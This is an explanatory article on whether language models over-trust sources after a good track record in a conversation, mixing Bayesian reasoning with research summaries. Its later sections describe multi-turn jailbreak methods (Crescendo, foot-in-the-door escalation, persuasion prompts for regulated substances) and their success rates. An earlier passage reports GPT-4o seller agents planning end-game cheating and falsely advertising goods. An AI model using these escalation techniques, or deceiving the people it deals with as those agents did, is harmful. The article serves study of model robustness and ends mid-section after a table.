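# Does a good track record earlier in a conversation make language models over-trust a source?

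## What counts as a source and as a track record for a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do agents, which also read files, call other programs and exchange messages with other AI systems. In all these uses, the model receives statements and requests from parties it has little information about. A "source" is any such party: the user, a person or document the user quotes, a tool, or another AI.

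People rely on experience to decide how closely to check a source. They check a new bookkeeper more closely than one whose figures have always added up, and usually that is sensible. A language model may do something similar within a single conversation, and it may overdo it. It might help with something it would have refused at the start after a series of innocent questions, or repeat a false statement from a web page after nine correct ones. Over-trust means believing or obeying a source more than its record and the stakes justify. How much trust a record justifies is partly a mathematical question, but we first need to answer the simpler question of what counts as a record for a language model.

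Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true. It "complies" with a request if it does what the request asks, rather than refusing or helping only in part. Both words describe the model's output and leave open whether any internal state corresponds to them.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model receives the whole conversation so far as one text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that "specifies the source of each message". The five roles are system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) and tool (a program whose output the model reads). The application sets these labels, and software then joins the messages into one sequence, with a marker at the start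 of each turn.

Role labels identify sources only roughly. OpenAI describes the user role as being for end users' input but also as a catch-all for other data, and adds that in applications built on its models the assistant cannot tell whether a separate end user exists. A pasted newspaper article, an email from the user's boss and the user's own opinion may all be labeled "user", and then only the wording and punctuation inside the message distinguish them.

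A language model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless somebody supplies it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while, but this changes only where the conversation is stored. A product that seems to remember a customer from last month typically does so by adding notes about last month to the input. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, according to OpenAI, the software cuts it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. Late in a long conversation, the input may therefore no longer include the early exchanges in which a source proved reliable.

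The text also does not prove that the earlier turns happened. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, and its sample code includes one written by hand. OpenAI also allows this. A developer can therefore write a whole conversation history with a user who never existed. Researchers do this so that they can change one turn and hold the others fixed. A forged history and a genuine one with the same wording are the same input to the model. For a language model, a source's track record can therefore only be what the current input contains about the source's earlier behaviour.

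The role labels therefore matter a great deal, though their effect varies between models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same message into a conversation under the assistant, user and system labels, changing only the label. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download), the internal activity for the assistant version was distinct from that for the other two. Seven of those 13 also answered correctly when asked who had written the message. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for messages under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for the others. When the team edited the internal activity on a user's message to resemble that on an assistant's message, the models became more likely to claim the user's words as their own, some only slightly and some almost completely.

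The other twelve models showed neither the internal mark nor the recognition, so it is doubtful that they distinguish the user's record from the assistant's. They still might, because a label could affect their behaviour in ways that these measures miss.

### Whose record, and a record of what

A track record can belong to the user, to a third party (a quoted expert, a document, a tool, another AI) or to the assistant itself. The assistant is included because its earlier turns are also part of the input and have effects of their own. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages unchanged and replaced every assistant reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged". The final answers improved by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the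 gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with a replacement as long as the original reply, so the shorter text does not explain it. These effects are modest and concern how well models do tasks, not whom they believe or obey, but they show that the assistant's turns cannot be treated the same way as the user's.

Records also come in two kinds. An accuracy record consists of statements that proved right or wrong, and a conduct record consists of requests that were harmless or harmful. The assistant makes few requests, so its conduct record consists of whether it answered or refused other people's requests. Either kind of record might affect belief or compliance. That makes twelve possible combinations, of which the following eight matter in practice.

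| Whose record | Kind of record | Outcome | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Accuracy | Believing a claim | A user gets five dates in French history right, then gives a sixth that is obscure. |
| User | Conduct | Believing a claim | A user asks ten harmless cooking questions, then states a wrong safe temperature for chicken. |
| User | Conduct | Complying with a request | A user asks ten harmless questions about a home network, then asks for a way into the neighbour's. |
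| Third party | Accuracy | Believing a claim | A currency tool has returned nine correct rates and now returns a tenth. |
| Third party | Accuracy | Complying with a request | A web page with correct train times also contains an instruction to forward the user's emails. |
| Third party | Conduct | Complying with a request | Another firm's AI has asked only for meeting times and now asks for the customer list. |
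| Assistant | Accuracy | Believing a claim | The assistant worked out a subtotal earlier and now builds the final bill on it. |
| Assistant | Conduct | Complying with a request | The assistant has answered everything so far, and the next request is one it would normally refuse. |

The cook's ten questions in the table are no evidence of accuracy, because they contain no claims that could be right or wrong. An expert in food safety and a person who knows nothing about it could have asked the same ten. (Some questions do presuppose a claim that a listener can check, such as the date in "Why did the treaty of 1848 fail?") The ten questions are evidence about the user's conduct, though perhaps weak evidence, because a person with bad intentions can also ask harmless questions and loses little by doing so.

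Statements alone do not make an accuracy record. The model also needs a way to tell which ones are correct, either from what it learned in training or from the input. If a user makes ten remarks about her employer that the model cannot check, the input contains no record of her accuracy. An experimenter can avoid this problem by describing a source's record instead of displaying it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes an answer to an independent source with a documented accuracy rate of 90%, and compares this with a user who merely states a belief. Described and displayed records are not interchangeable, because a model might respond to a stated figure of 90% but fail to work it out from nine right answers and one wrong one.

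When a model decides whether to comply with a source, much of the source's standing comes from its role, not its behaviour. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's earlier messages have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. A user therefore doesn't need a good track record to get help with an ordinary request, while the web page with the train times gains no authority from having been accurate. If its accuracy makes a model more willing to forward the emails, that is a mistake by OpenAI's standard, however strong the evidence that the page is reliable. With the user's own requests, whether a good track record has made the model too compliant is a matter of degree.

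OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". He also found several new pages on context, in which OpenAI directs models to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. This is close to a ban on over-trust, although it doesn't specify how much generalising is too much.

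### Reliability learned in training

A model also favors some sources over others before a conversation starts. Training adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, on enormous amounts of text, where an encyclopedia presumably predicts what other documents say better than an anonymous forum does. A conversation normally does not change the parameters. Two older experiments showed on a small scale that training can teach a model which source to prefer.

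Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave GPT-3 additional training on descriptions of 60 made-up chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained an unattributed description that matched one outlet's, which effectively showed which outlet was right. When asked about the other 20, the model gave the TechNews version in 98% of cases if TechNews had always been right, 92% if it had been right three times in four, and 60% if the two outlets had been equally reliable. These percentages do not show how confident the model was, because nearly always choosing the more reliable outlet is sensible when only one answer is allowed. The test covered only recall of the descriptions, and early attempts to make the model act on the better outlet's description were inconclusive.

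In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model absorbs new statements differently depending on how reliable it has learned their source to be. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases and trained Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements about who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two random strings, representing two sources. The statements always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data if they began with one string, and never did if they began with the other. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements with both strings, but without corresponding questions and answers. Afterwards, its answers followed the new statements with the reliable string more than those with the unreliable one.

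Because the strings had no meaning beforehand, only the first round can explain the difference. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it grew as the string predicted the truth more reliably. Contrary to this pattern, when the team asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a brand-new string than with the reliable one. The team was unsure why.

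In both experiments, the models learned through changes to their parameters. A conversation doesn't change the parameters and usually contains far fewer examples, so neither result shows that a model can learn whom to trust within ten turns. But the results are a reason to interpret everyday cases carefully, because if a model readily accepts a claim from a famous newspaper, its training may fully explain that, regardless of what the newspaper got right or wrong earlier in the chat.

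### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations of what a record in the input does.

One claim is that a model treats a user who has so far asked only for harmless things as safer to help. Here the track record is the user's past conduct, and trust means complying with the user's requests. The claim extends naturally to another AI that sends the model requests.

Another explanation is that the model continues its own earlier pattern: it has answered until now, so it answers again. The relevant record is then the assistant's conduct, and the outcome is again compliance. The clearest case is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the input with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. In an ordinary chat, this explanation is hard to tell from earned trust, because the user's harmless questions usually get helpful replies, so the two records grow together.

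On a third view, the model weighs claims by how reliable their source appears. This view concerns how the accuracy records of users and third parties affect what the model believes. The line between this and sycophancy, a model's excessive deference to what the user believes or prefers, is disputed.

The remaining possibility is that the model largely ignores track records and responds to the latest message much as it would with no history. Every row of the table would then show little or no change.

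## What a reasonable listener would conclude from a track record

Under three of these four explanations, a track record changes how a model behaves, but that change is not necessarily a mistake. It is sensible to take an adviser more seriously after eighteen good answers out of twenty. A model over-trusts a source when it trusts it more than the record justifies, and probability theory can help to work out how much trust is justified. It gives a fairly exact answer for accuracy records, but for conduct records the answer depends heavily on how dishonest people behave before they reveal themselves.

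### From a record to a reliability

Suppose a source has made n statements that the listener could check, and k of them were right. The simplest estimate of the source's reliability is k/n. This fails for short records, because a source that has been right once out of once would count as infallible. A better method assigns a probability to each possible level of reliability and updates those probabilities after each checked statement.

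The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve, and its average is a/(a + b). Updating is then only a matter of counting: each right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b. A listener who knows nothing about the source can start with a = b = 1, which makes every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being what the listener believes before seeing the evidence. After k right answers in n, the average is

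(k + 1)/(n + 2)

and this is also the probability that the source's next statement will be right.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this method for rating traders on sites such as eBay. In their worked example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give an expected success rate of 8/10. A source with 18 right answers in 20 gets 19/22, or about 0.86, slightly less than its actual rate of 0.90 because twenty answers are a small sample. A source with 10 right in 20 gets 11/22, or 0.50.

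The listener's estimate for a stranger is also 0.50, but it is held much less firmly. One right answer raises it to 0.67, while one more right answer from the source with ten right in twenty raises that source's estimate only to 0.52.

### From reliability to belief

A reliable source is sometimes wrong, and the listener usually has an opinion too. The easiest way to combine the source's statement with the listener's opinion is to use odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

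Take a multiple-choice question with K options and a source that picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The source endorses option X. If X is right, the chance of that endorsement was r. If X is wrong, the source must have made an error and also landed on X among the K − 1 wrong options, which has a chance of (1 − r)/(K − 1). The likelihood ratio is r divided by this chance. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the endorsement shifts the log-odds of X by

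log[(K − 1)r/(1 − r)]

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-option version as its benchmark. The two small models compared with this benchmark differed greatly from it.

With four options and r = 0.25, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the log-odds do not change, because a source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than guessing. Below 25%, the source does worse than guessing, so its endorsement lowers the log-odds. At r = 0.9, an endorsement multiplies the odds by 27. If the listener gave a claim a 3% probability beforehand, its odds rise from 3:97 to 81:97, a probability of about 46%.

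A listener can therefore reason well and still adopt a reliable source's error. Suppose a listener gives 90% to the correct answer, 5% to one wrong answer and 5% to the other two together. If a source with r = 0.9 endorses the first wrong answer, its probability rises to 59% and that of the correct answer falls to 39%. The listener now favours a wrong answer, but over many such cases updating this way does better than ignoring the source. Counting every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as over-trust would therefore misclassify reasonable listeners.

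In practice the listener has to infer r from the record, and for a single new claim can use the average from the Beta update in its place. With four options, an endorsement from the source with 18 right answers in 20 then multiplies the odds by 19. An endorsement from a stranger multiplies them by 3, because under the uniform prior a stranger is expected to be right half the time, twice as often as by guessing. The record itself therefore accounts for a factor of 19/3, or about 6.3. This factor is what matters for over-trust in a conversation, since the listener would have given the stranger some weight anyway.

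The formula assumes that errors fall at random, but they often don't, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer. If eight in ten of the source's errors land on that answer, then an endorsement of it at r = 0.9 multiplies the odds by only about 11 and raises the claim held at 3% to 26% instead of 46%. Log-odds also add up only for independent evidence, and a source that states the same claim three times has usually given the listener one piece of evidence.

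### What harmless requests show

Requests are neither right nor wrong, so conduct records need a different calculation. Here the listener wants to know whether the person asking is honest or an attacker, meaning someone who seeks help in causing harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of users are attackers. Suppose also that certain requests are telling: an attacker makes one with a chance of 0.2 on any turn, and an honest user with a chance of 0.001. (Honest users do sometimes make them. A novelist or a locksmith may have a good reason.)

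In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 are attackers. On the first turn, about 200 attackers and 99 honest users make a telling request, so a user who makes one has about a 67% chance of being an attacker.

Now suppose the request comes only after ten harmless turns. An attacker has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of getting through ten turns without a telling request, compared with 99% for an honest user. This leaves about 107 attackers and 98,000 honest users. On the eleventh turn, about 21 of these attackers and 98 of the honest users make a telling request, so someone who makes one now has about an 18% chance of being an attacker. On these numbers, it may be quite reasonable for a listener to refuse the direct request but grant the same request after ten harmless turns.

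The whole reduction depends on the assumption that attackers do not hide. If they all imitate honest users perfectly for ten turns and only then behave like attackers, the harmless turns are equally likely from both groups, so they provide no evidence and the probability stays at 67%. If half of the attackers hide in this way, the probability is 53%, and if a tenth do, it is 29%. It rises to 91% if every attacker behaves well for ten turns and always makes the telling request on the eleventh. In that case, a harmless lead-up followed by such a request should make the listener more suspicious than the request alone would at the rates assumed above.

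The listener sees the same ten turns in all of these cases. How strong they are as evidence depends on how differently the two groups behave, which the listener can't learn from the conversation. Anyone can ask ten harmless questions, but a run of correct answers on a hard subject takes knowledge. Such a run is better evidence in that respect, though a knowledgeable source may still have bad intentions.

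### Sources that build a record in order to spend it

Economists have studied this problem for decades. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled situations in which someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can demonstrate reliability. This gives people a reason to build a reputation, which they do by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or useful services. Sobel also described when it is in their interest to exploit that reputation.

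Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. If the listener thinks that enemies lie half the time, five true statements raise the probability of a friend to 32/33, or 97%. But an enemy who is waiting for the statement that matters also tells the truth five times. If all enemies wait, the probability stays at one half, and a listener who has arrived at 97% will trust the sixth statement far too much.

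Track records still have some value. If every enemy waited for an important occasion to lie, listeners would learn to believe small statements and doubt large ones, and some enemies would then do better to lie early, while listeners still believed them. An enemy who supplies accurate and valuable information for a year also helps the person they mean to harm, and not every enemy can give that much help without defeating their own purpose. A record therefore deserves more weight the more a dishonest source would have had to give up to build it.

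Jøsang and Ismail describe an eBay case in which building a good reputation took little effort compared with the money to be gained by abusing it. Three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805, and the buyer withdrew only at the last moment. Two of the sellers had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales.

AI systems have produced something similar in a simulated market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. They told the sellers that their sole objective was to maximise profit. A high-quality item cost $4 to produce and sold for $8, while a low-quality item cost $2 and sold for $3. The instructions also allowed sellers to advertise a low-quality item as high-quality and listed the profit from doing so as $6, compared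 with $4 for selling a real high-quality item. A buyer deceived this way was $4 worse off. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and left a public rating.

In each round, the team also asked every seller hypothetical questions and kept the answers out of the seller's memory. For one question, sellers had to imagine that this was the last round and that their reputations would then be deleted. In all five runs, every seller said it would switch to low quality. The sellers were less inclined to invest in a reputation, with only 23% of their answers favouring price cuts to gain a high rating quickly.

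The unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question offered two options and presented one of them as the way to maximise profit, the sellers' only goal. Their actual conduct was milder, and they falsely advertised about 26% of listed items as high-quality. The sellers rarely mentioned deception in their written reasoning early on but did so much more in rounds eight to ten, as one would expect if they were exploiting their reputations before the end. However, buyers had so much money that every item sold regardless of ratings. A seller who understood this would have cheated from the first round, so incentives alone don't easily explain the late increase. The experiment is best read as showing that a language model can plan to cheat at the end when its instructions permit false advertising and list the profit from it, even without ordering it to deceive anyone. It gives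 little idea of how often AI sources would do so elsewhere.

Lei and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not rely on the seller's past. Sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a claim of high quality, and they lost the deposit if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. In the runs that compared the two systems, falsely advertised sales fell from about 46 per run to 14. Unlike a good rating, which shows only that earlier claims were honest, a deposit makes the present claim expensive to fake.

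A language model has less reason to trust a user's track record than an eBay buyer has to trust a seller's. Asking harmless questions takes an attacker almost no effort, and if one conversation fails, the attacker can start another with a clean record. Attackers can also learn by trial and error how many harmless turns they need. If ten reliably led the model to comply, attackers would supply ten, and those turns would no longer distinguish them from honest users. The 18% in the earlier example could hold only while few attackers did this.

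The same worry is stronger for documents. Whoever writes a web page writes the nine true statements and the false tenth together, already knowing what the tenth will be. A reader who treats the first nine as a track record may be relying on statements the writer included to gain the reader's trust.

### Other subjects, changing sources and high stakes

Even an honest source's record in one subject may reveal little about its reliability in another. The user who got five dates in French history right has shown some knowledge of French history and perhaps a good memory, but has given little evidence of knowing about food safety. A listener can allow for this by counting each answer from another subject as a fraction of an answer. Jøsang and Ismail similarly weight feedback by the value of the transaction, so that many trivial sales do not produce a high rating. If the listener counts each history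 answer as a quarter of an answer about food, 18 right in 20 gives an expected reliability of 0.79 instead of 0.86. If the subjects have nothing in common, the figure goes back to 0.50.

Difficulty matters within a subject too. A listener can score only the statements it can check, and these are probably easier than the ones it needs help with. A source that correctly names every capital city in Europe today may still be guessing about the capitals of medieval duchies. This is a general problem for language models, because a model that scores a source against what it already knows is using the questions on which it least needs the source.

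The simple Beta update also assumes that the source stays the same. ElSalamouny (2009) calls it a static model because it gives each party a fixed probability of success. But real sources change. A tool may break after an update, or a colleague may borrow the user's keyboard, while the label on the message stays the same. Jøsang and Ismail account for this by giving older results less weight. Suppose each answer counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. A source with 18 right answers out of 20 then has an expected reliability of 0.88 if its two errors came at the start and 0.73 if they came at the end. If all answers count equally, it is 0.86 in both cases.

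Fading also limits how high trust can go. With the factor of 0.9, the total weight of all past answers never exceeds ten, so even an endless run of right answers cannot lift the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92. This limit seems right for a source that could change at any moment, but if the source never changes, fading discounts older evidence that is still useful.

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulates tasks in which a program receives suggestions from an adviser of unknown quality. The program kept a running estimate of the adviser's quality, and one version also assumed a 5% chance at every step that the quality had changed. When the quality was in fact constant, this assumption lowered the average score by at most 0.3 points, in a task where scores were around 25. With the worst adviser in that task, a program that took suggestions without estimating their quality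 scored 12.4, compared with 21.6 for a program with no adviser and 23.6 for the one that learned how far to trust the adviser. So, at least in these tasks, a listener loses little by allowing for change and can lose a great deal by trusting every source equally.

The higher the stakes, the more probable a claim must be before a listener relies on it. Stakes don't in themselves change how probable the claim is, although a source with something to gain may pick a high-stakes moment to lie. If a currency tool has given nine correct rates, a listener can rely on the tenth to decide whether lunch is expensive, but it makes sense to check that rate elsewhere before transferring a million dollars.

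For requests, the rule is to comply only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, B the benefit of helping an honest user, and H the additional harm from helping an attacker. Helping is then worthwhile if

(1 − p)B > pH

In the attacker example, the direct request has p = 67%, and helping is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about half the benefit. If attackers do not hide, ten harmless turns lower p to 18%, and the harm can then be up to about four and a half times the benefit. The record changes the decision only for requests between these limits, because trivial requests were acceptable from the beginning and dangerous ones are still unacceptable after ten turns. In practice, a listener can also ask what the request is for or help with only the safe part of it.

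If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, p has to be below about 0.1%. If no attacker ever hides, 35 harmless turns bring p that low, and anyone could get help with almost anything by spending an afternoon on harmless conversation. But if just 1% of attackers imitate honest users until they make the telling request, p never falls below about 2%, however long the conversation lasts. For very dangerous requests, then, even a small share of patient attackers makes good conduct in a chat nearly irrelevant.

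### Which conclusions hold for any reasonable prior

One objection is that no single prior is correct. Nobody has shown that 1% of users are attackers, or that a stranger is equally likely to have any level of reliability. An experimenter can apparently make the same model look gullible or stubborn by changing the prior.

For the attacker example, the table below shows how much the choice matters.

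| Share of attackers among users | Probability of an attacker after a direct telling request | The same request after ten harmless turns, no attackers hide | The same request after ten harmless turns, all attackers hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 67% | 18% | 67% |
| 10% | 96% | 71% | 96% |

The probabilities vary enormously from row to row, so the objection is right about them. But if no attackers hide, ten harmless turns divide the odds that the user is an attacker by about 9 in every row, because that factor depends on how the two groups behave and not on how many attackers there are. If the groups behave identically until the telling request, the factor is 1, and the harmless turns are not evidence of honesty, whatever the prior. A listener who becomes more compliant because of them is then making a mistake, unless the earlier turns also changed what the request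 means or how much good an answer would do. For example, a question about a drug's maximum dose is easier to interpret after ten turns about a patient's prescription, whether or not the user has earned trust.

Accuracy records behave a little differently, because the prior affects the size of the change as well as the starting point. Compare the uniform prior with a sceptic's, a = 2 and b = 8, and a believer's, a = 8 and b = 2. Before any answers, the sceptic expects the source to be right 20% of the time and the believer 80%. After 18 right answers in 20, their estimates are 67% and 87%. After 10 in 20, they are 40% and 60%. Relative to a stranger's word, the better record makes the source's endorsement count 8 times as much for the sceptic, 6.3 times as much under the uniform prior, and 1.6 times as much for the believer.

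A model that gave a source's word five times as much weight after 18 right answers would therefore be within the reasonable range. Showing that this is too much would require separate evidence about the model's starting expectations. But any starting expectations that leave some doubt about a source's reliability should lead to more trust after 18 right answers than after 10, as long as the questions are comparable and the source has no reason to deceive. A model that gives both sources equal weight has therefore failed to use the record.

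## The view that harmless turns earn trust: evidence from multi-turn escalation

Multi-turn escalation is a type of jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker starts with harmless requests and gradually works up to a harmful one. This often succeeds, and its success is the main evidence for the view that a model becomes less cautious once a user has behaved well for a while.

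### The foot-in-the-door effect in people

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. According to a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, this may work because agreeing to the small request produces trust, commitment or compassion toward the person who made it. People may instead become committed to a cause, regardless of who is asking.

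Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and found support for six processes, including a wish to be consistent and a change in how people see themselves. Neither of these requires a better opinion of the person making the request. For example, someone who signs a petition may conclude that they are the kind of person who supports such causes, and then donate.

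The effect is also small. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found a correlation of 0.17 between a small first request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of the people asked agree overall, this corresponds to about 58% agreement with the small request first and 42% without it. The effect also appeared only for prosocial topics, which do not include requests for help with a crime. So even if models have absorbed human habits from their training text, the human results give little reason to expect a large effect for harmful requests.

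### The case for earned trust

The effects in models are still large. The best-known method is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024. It starts with harmless questions. Each later message builds on the model's previous reply and moves slightly closer to the real goal. A 2025 method named after the foot-in-the-door effect also moves from safe topics to sensitive ones in small steps. Most of the messages look innocent on their own.

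In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and on a version hardened with extra training against jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 64% of the time against the original and 54% against the hardened version. In earlier tests by another team, single-message attacks of unfamiliar kinds succeeded against the hardened version 3.8% of the time on average.

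In a much larger experiment, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from human psychology, such as authority and flattery. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances, and paired each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone. Over 126,000 conversations, the persuasive prompts raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures include partial help, such as naming ingredients without quantities.

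The principle of commitment, also called the foot-in-the-door effect, produced the largest increase. The user first made an easier, related request and then asked for the target substance. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, while the other six principles together raised it from about 34% to 46%.

If trust in the user caused that increase, it was far too much trust. In the attacker example above, a single harmless turn divides the odds that the user is an attacker by only 1.25, even if no attacker hides. The first request in this experiment also concerned a related substance, so it was not clearly innocent, and a careful listener might well have become more suspicious.

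But the experiment does not show that trust was the cause. The control for commitment had no earlier turn, so the persuasive version added an earlier request from the user, a conversation already about chemistry, and the model's own helpful answer all at once. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. The seven control prompts requested the same six substances from the same three models, yet average compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles. They also chose substances for which the models sometimes helped and sometimes refused, which leaves the most room for a change of prompt to affect compliance.

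Some of the models' behaviour is evidence against the view that harmless turns earn trust. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". That is closer to how listeners should respond when they notice someone building goodwill in order to use it.

### Extra attempts

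A user who sends ten messages may succeed simply because they had ten chances, even if the model's view of them hasn't changed. Models choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a request several times and then grant it. If a direct request succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

A fair comparison therefore includes more than one try at the direct request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes such a baseline, in which a model answers each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording each time and no jailbreak.

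*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks that includes experiments, compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests. The direct attack made each request once. The persistent attack repeated the request after each refusal, slightly rephrased, for a fixed number of attempts. The escalation attack used the foot-in-the-door method in a conversation about as long as the persistent attack's.

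| Model | Direct | Persistent | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only two to six percentage points, while escalation added at least 39, so the number of messages alone clearly does not explain the difference. But repeating a request within one conversation is a weak substitute for trying it again in a new one. If the attempts had been independent and every request equally hard, a single retry would have raised GPT-4o's rate from 12% to about 23%, more than the whole series of retries achieved. GPT-4o may always refuse some requests. Or earlier refusals may have made further refusals more likely, which would not happen in a new conversation.

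*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on four models under common conditions. In the generous setting, an attack could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. In the strict setting, it had at most ten exchanges, could retry a turn no more than three times, and could not start over. The success rates of three attacks fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points under the strict limits, so much of their success had come from searching through many attempts. Crescendo's success rate never fell by more than about three points, and the foot-in-the-door method's never by more than eight, so these two methods don't depend on a very large number of tries.

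Zhang and colleagues also found that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. The judges were language models, and the original studies had used different ones. The foot-in-the-door method succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time by its own judge's standard, but 18% of the time when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74% to 65%. Li and colleagues report a 71% success rate for escalation against GPT-4o, which is much closer to 87% than to 18%, so part of the gap in their table may consist of answers that stay on a sensitive subject without providing what the request asked for.

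With both the strict limits and the three judges, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 67% of the time and against the newer GPT-5 18% of the time. The foot-in-the-door method, which is modelled most closely on the human effect, succeeded 18% and 8% of the time, the lowest rates of the five attacks on both models.

### Adapting to the model's replies

The model's replies also show the attacker what it is willing to discuss, and the attacker can use this in the next message. To find out how much this and other features mattered, Zhang and colleagues took Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its equivalent from another attack. Replacing the component that writes the messages made the attack substantially less successful. Replacing the components that revise failed messages or decide when to retry had more moderate effects.

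Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that remained effective under strict conditions, write each message after seeing the previous reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the first two did better. If so, it would be some evidence against the idea of earned trust, because ten harmless questions make an equally good record whether the user prepared them in advance or tailored them to the replies. However, the components that write the messages also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

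Adaptation can also improve the record artificially. In the automated attacks by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacking program could go back to an earlier point up to ten times when a message failed. A successful conversation may therefore show a cooperative user and a cooperative model, with no trace of the requests that the model refused along the way.

Some attacks succeed with the first message, before the user has any track record in the conversation. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a program trained to manipulate another AI agent reached a peak success rate of 73% with one message and 77% with up to three. In *PsychJail* (2026), successful persuasive attacks on four models took 1.2 to 1.4 turns on average, although the training had rewarded early success.

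### A conduct record that gets worse

An escalating user's record gets worse as the conversation goes on, because each request is a little more troubling than the last. A listener who judges people by their conduct should trust this user less than someone who has asked only mild questions, especially if recent behaviour counts for more. So if harmless turns work by earning trust, a steady series of mild questions should be at least as effective as escalation at getting a model to comply with a harmful request.

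Li and colleagues ran a second experiment that allows this comparison. Before each harmful target request, they asked the model a series of other questions, each labeled for how malicious it was. In one version, the questions became steadily more malicious. In another, questions of low malice recurred throughout. In the third, the levels were mixed in random order. All three versions had the same number of turns.

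| Model | Rising malice | Repeated low malice | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

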